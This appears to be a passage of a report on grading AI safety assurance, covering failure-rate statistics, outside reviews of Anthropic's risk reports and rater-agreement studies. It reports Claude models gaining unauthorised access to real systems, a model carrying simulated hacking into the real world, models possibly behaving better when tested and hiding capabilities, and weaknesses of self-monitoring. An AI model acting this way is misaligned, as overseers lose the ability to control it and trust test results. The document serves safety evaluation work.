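People who rate unintended behaviour should borrow from threat analysis. They can ask what harm the model could do if it tried, list the paths open to it and assume it takes the easiest. When they judge whether people would notice, they should assume the model hides its actions. A second copy of the same model makes a poor monitor because, like duplicated software, it may have the same flaw.

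Both levels need this kind of analysis, but they call for different protections, which is a reason to keep them separate. Vetting customers helps against misuse but does nothing about an agent that sabotages code, and limiting the agent's permissions won't stop a customer from asking about weapons. Some incidents involve both problems and belong on both teams' lists. In one, AISI asked for hacking within a simulation, and the model carried it into the real world.

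### Failure rates that nobody knows

Nine of 43 runs is about 21 per cent. If the runs were a fair sample, the underlying rate for that test could plausibly be between 11 and 35 per cent.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these. All four happened in cybersecurity tests from one partner, who had connected the models to the internet by mistake. Most of the other transcripts offered no comparable opportunity. The overall rate of about eight incidents per billion transcripts would be respectable for a hardware target, but it understates how often the models gain such access when they have the opportunity.

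Anthropic also undercounted at first. Its initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set in August.

More testing would not produce a usable rate for rare failures. If a model completes 3,000 test conversations without a failure, its developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, provided the tests resemble real use. With a million such conversations a day, that would still allow up to 1,000 failures daily. The illustrative scheme therefore grades the evidence and sets no failure rates. The drawback is that two models with the same levels, both properly assessed, could pose very different risks.

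### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a brake controller, an AI model might behave better because an engineer is watching. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI investigated the incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about why. Developers may have trained the newer models better, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested. If they recognised the test, their good results would be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

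At levels 3 and 4, an assessor could refuse to count good behaviour in a test until someone had checked whether the model can tell the test from real work. One way to check is to ask the model to sort a mixture of test records and genuine ones. If it gets nearly all of them right, the test is unconvincing. A result near 50 per cent is better, though a model could also score that low by deliberately hiding its ability.

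Records of real use avoid part of this difficulty. In its March review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) drew some of its confidence from weeks of public use without major incidents. That evidence arrives only after release, which is too late if the first failure could be catastrophic. The company with the research agent could at first let the agent only suggest changes, then widen its permissions as the record grew.

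A model that hides its abilities would do more damage to the scheme than one that behaves well only in tests, because raters would underestimate the worst credible harm and both levels would be too low before any assessor started work. Anthropic's own argument also depends on models not hiding their abilities, since its first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

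### What outside reviewers could establish

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, as Anthropic had claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the report's public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

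The illustrative scheme would record these findings separately. Limited capabilities lower the harm rating, and with it the assurance level. The inadequate argument means that the evidence would fall short of a high level if the models needed one. Summarizing both findings as "the risk is low" obscures what changes when a more capable model arrives. The harm rating goes up, and the developer can no longer rely on limited capabilities, which were the main reason for judging the risk low.

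Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Since they did not examine the models themselves for the review, they had less access than even AAL-1 normally provides. They could still identify serious gaps, because a reader can find flaws in an argument without testing anything, though confirming that a model is safe takes much more.

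METR has since received far more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment teams. They also received company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

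The developer can still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing.

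METR's staff therefore have better grounds for confidence than their readers do. A carmaker is in a similar position to those readers when a chip supplier shows it only the summary of a security evaluation. A published assurance level should come with a statement of what the assessor saw and how much of it outsiders can check, because the public has to trust the auditor when an audit involves deep access but the report is heavily redacted.

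### How closely raters agree on AI security

A graded scheme also depends on different people giving the same ratings. Two studies from 2026 measured this agreement for the security of AI systems, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) had two assessors score 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects. The assessors used a scale from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong) and relied only on listed files in a fixed copy of each project. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 29.

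*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) studied threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight raters each assessed 15 threats from a set of 25, and 111 of their 120 ratings (92.5 per cent) fell in the same severity band as the reference rating.

| | Huang and colleagues | Aviv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 2 | 8 |
| What they judged | How well projects implement security controls | How severe threats are |
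| What the researchers compared | The scores that the assessors chose | Bands calculated from 21 separate answers |
| Compared with | Each other | One earlier rater |
| Exact agreement | 60.0% | 92.5% |

The assessors agreed in 60 per cent of cases, but they would have matched in about 32 per cent by chance, given how often each used each score. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41. In half of the 18 matches, both assessors gave a 0, meaning they found no evidence of a control. They tended to disagree where a document described a practice but no file proved that anyone enforced it. In the worst case, one assessor gave a project's vulnerability scanning 0 and the other gave it 2.

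Aviv and colleagues' raters never chose a band. They answered 11 questions from CVSS, the vulnerability scoring system, and scored ten factors, such as autonomy and use of tools, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then calculated:

score = (CVSS score + sum of the ten factors) ÷ 2 × 0.97

A score from 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium and one from 7.0 to 8.9 is High. Bands this wide can hide disagreement. In one example, the threat of an attacker reusing a payment authorisation scores 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 with several, both Medium. Near a boundary, a small difference can change the band. The threat of an attacker planting misleading text before the user approves a payment scores 7.2, or High. If a rater lowered one factor from 1 to 0.5, the score would fall to 6.9, or Medium.

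The researchers deliberately included threats near the High boundary, so the agreement is a good result for their method. It doesn't show that the bands are correct, because the reference came from one person's ratings. Another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.80, but its confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98.

The illustrative scheme would hide some disagreement between raters in the same way. The research agent gets behaviour level 4 whether they rate human ability 2 or 3, so a trial would have to compare the separate ratings as well as the resulting levels.

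No one in either study had to estimate the worst harm a general-purpose model could do, or whether its users would notice in time. Those judgements are closer to controllability, which car experts also find hard to rate. In a first trial, several teams could independently rate the chatbot and the research agent from the same descriptions, then discuss a set of worked examples and rate both again.
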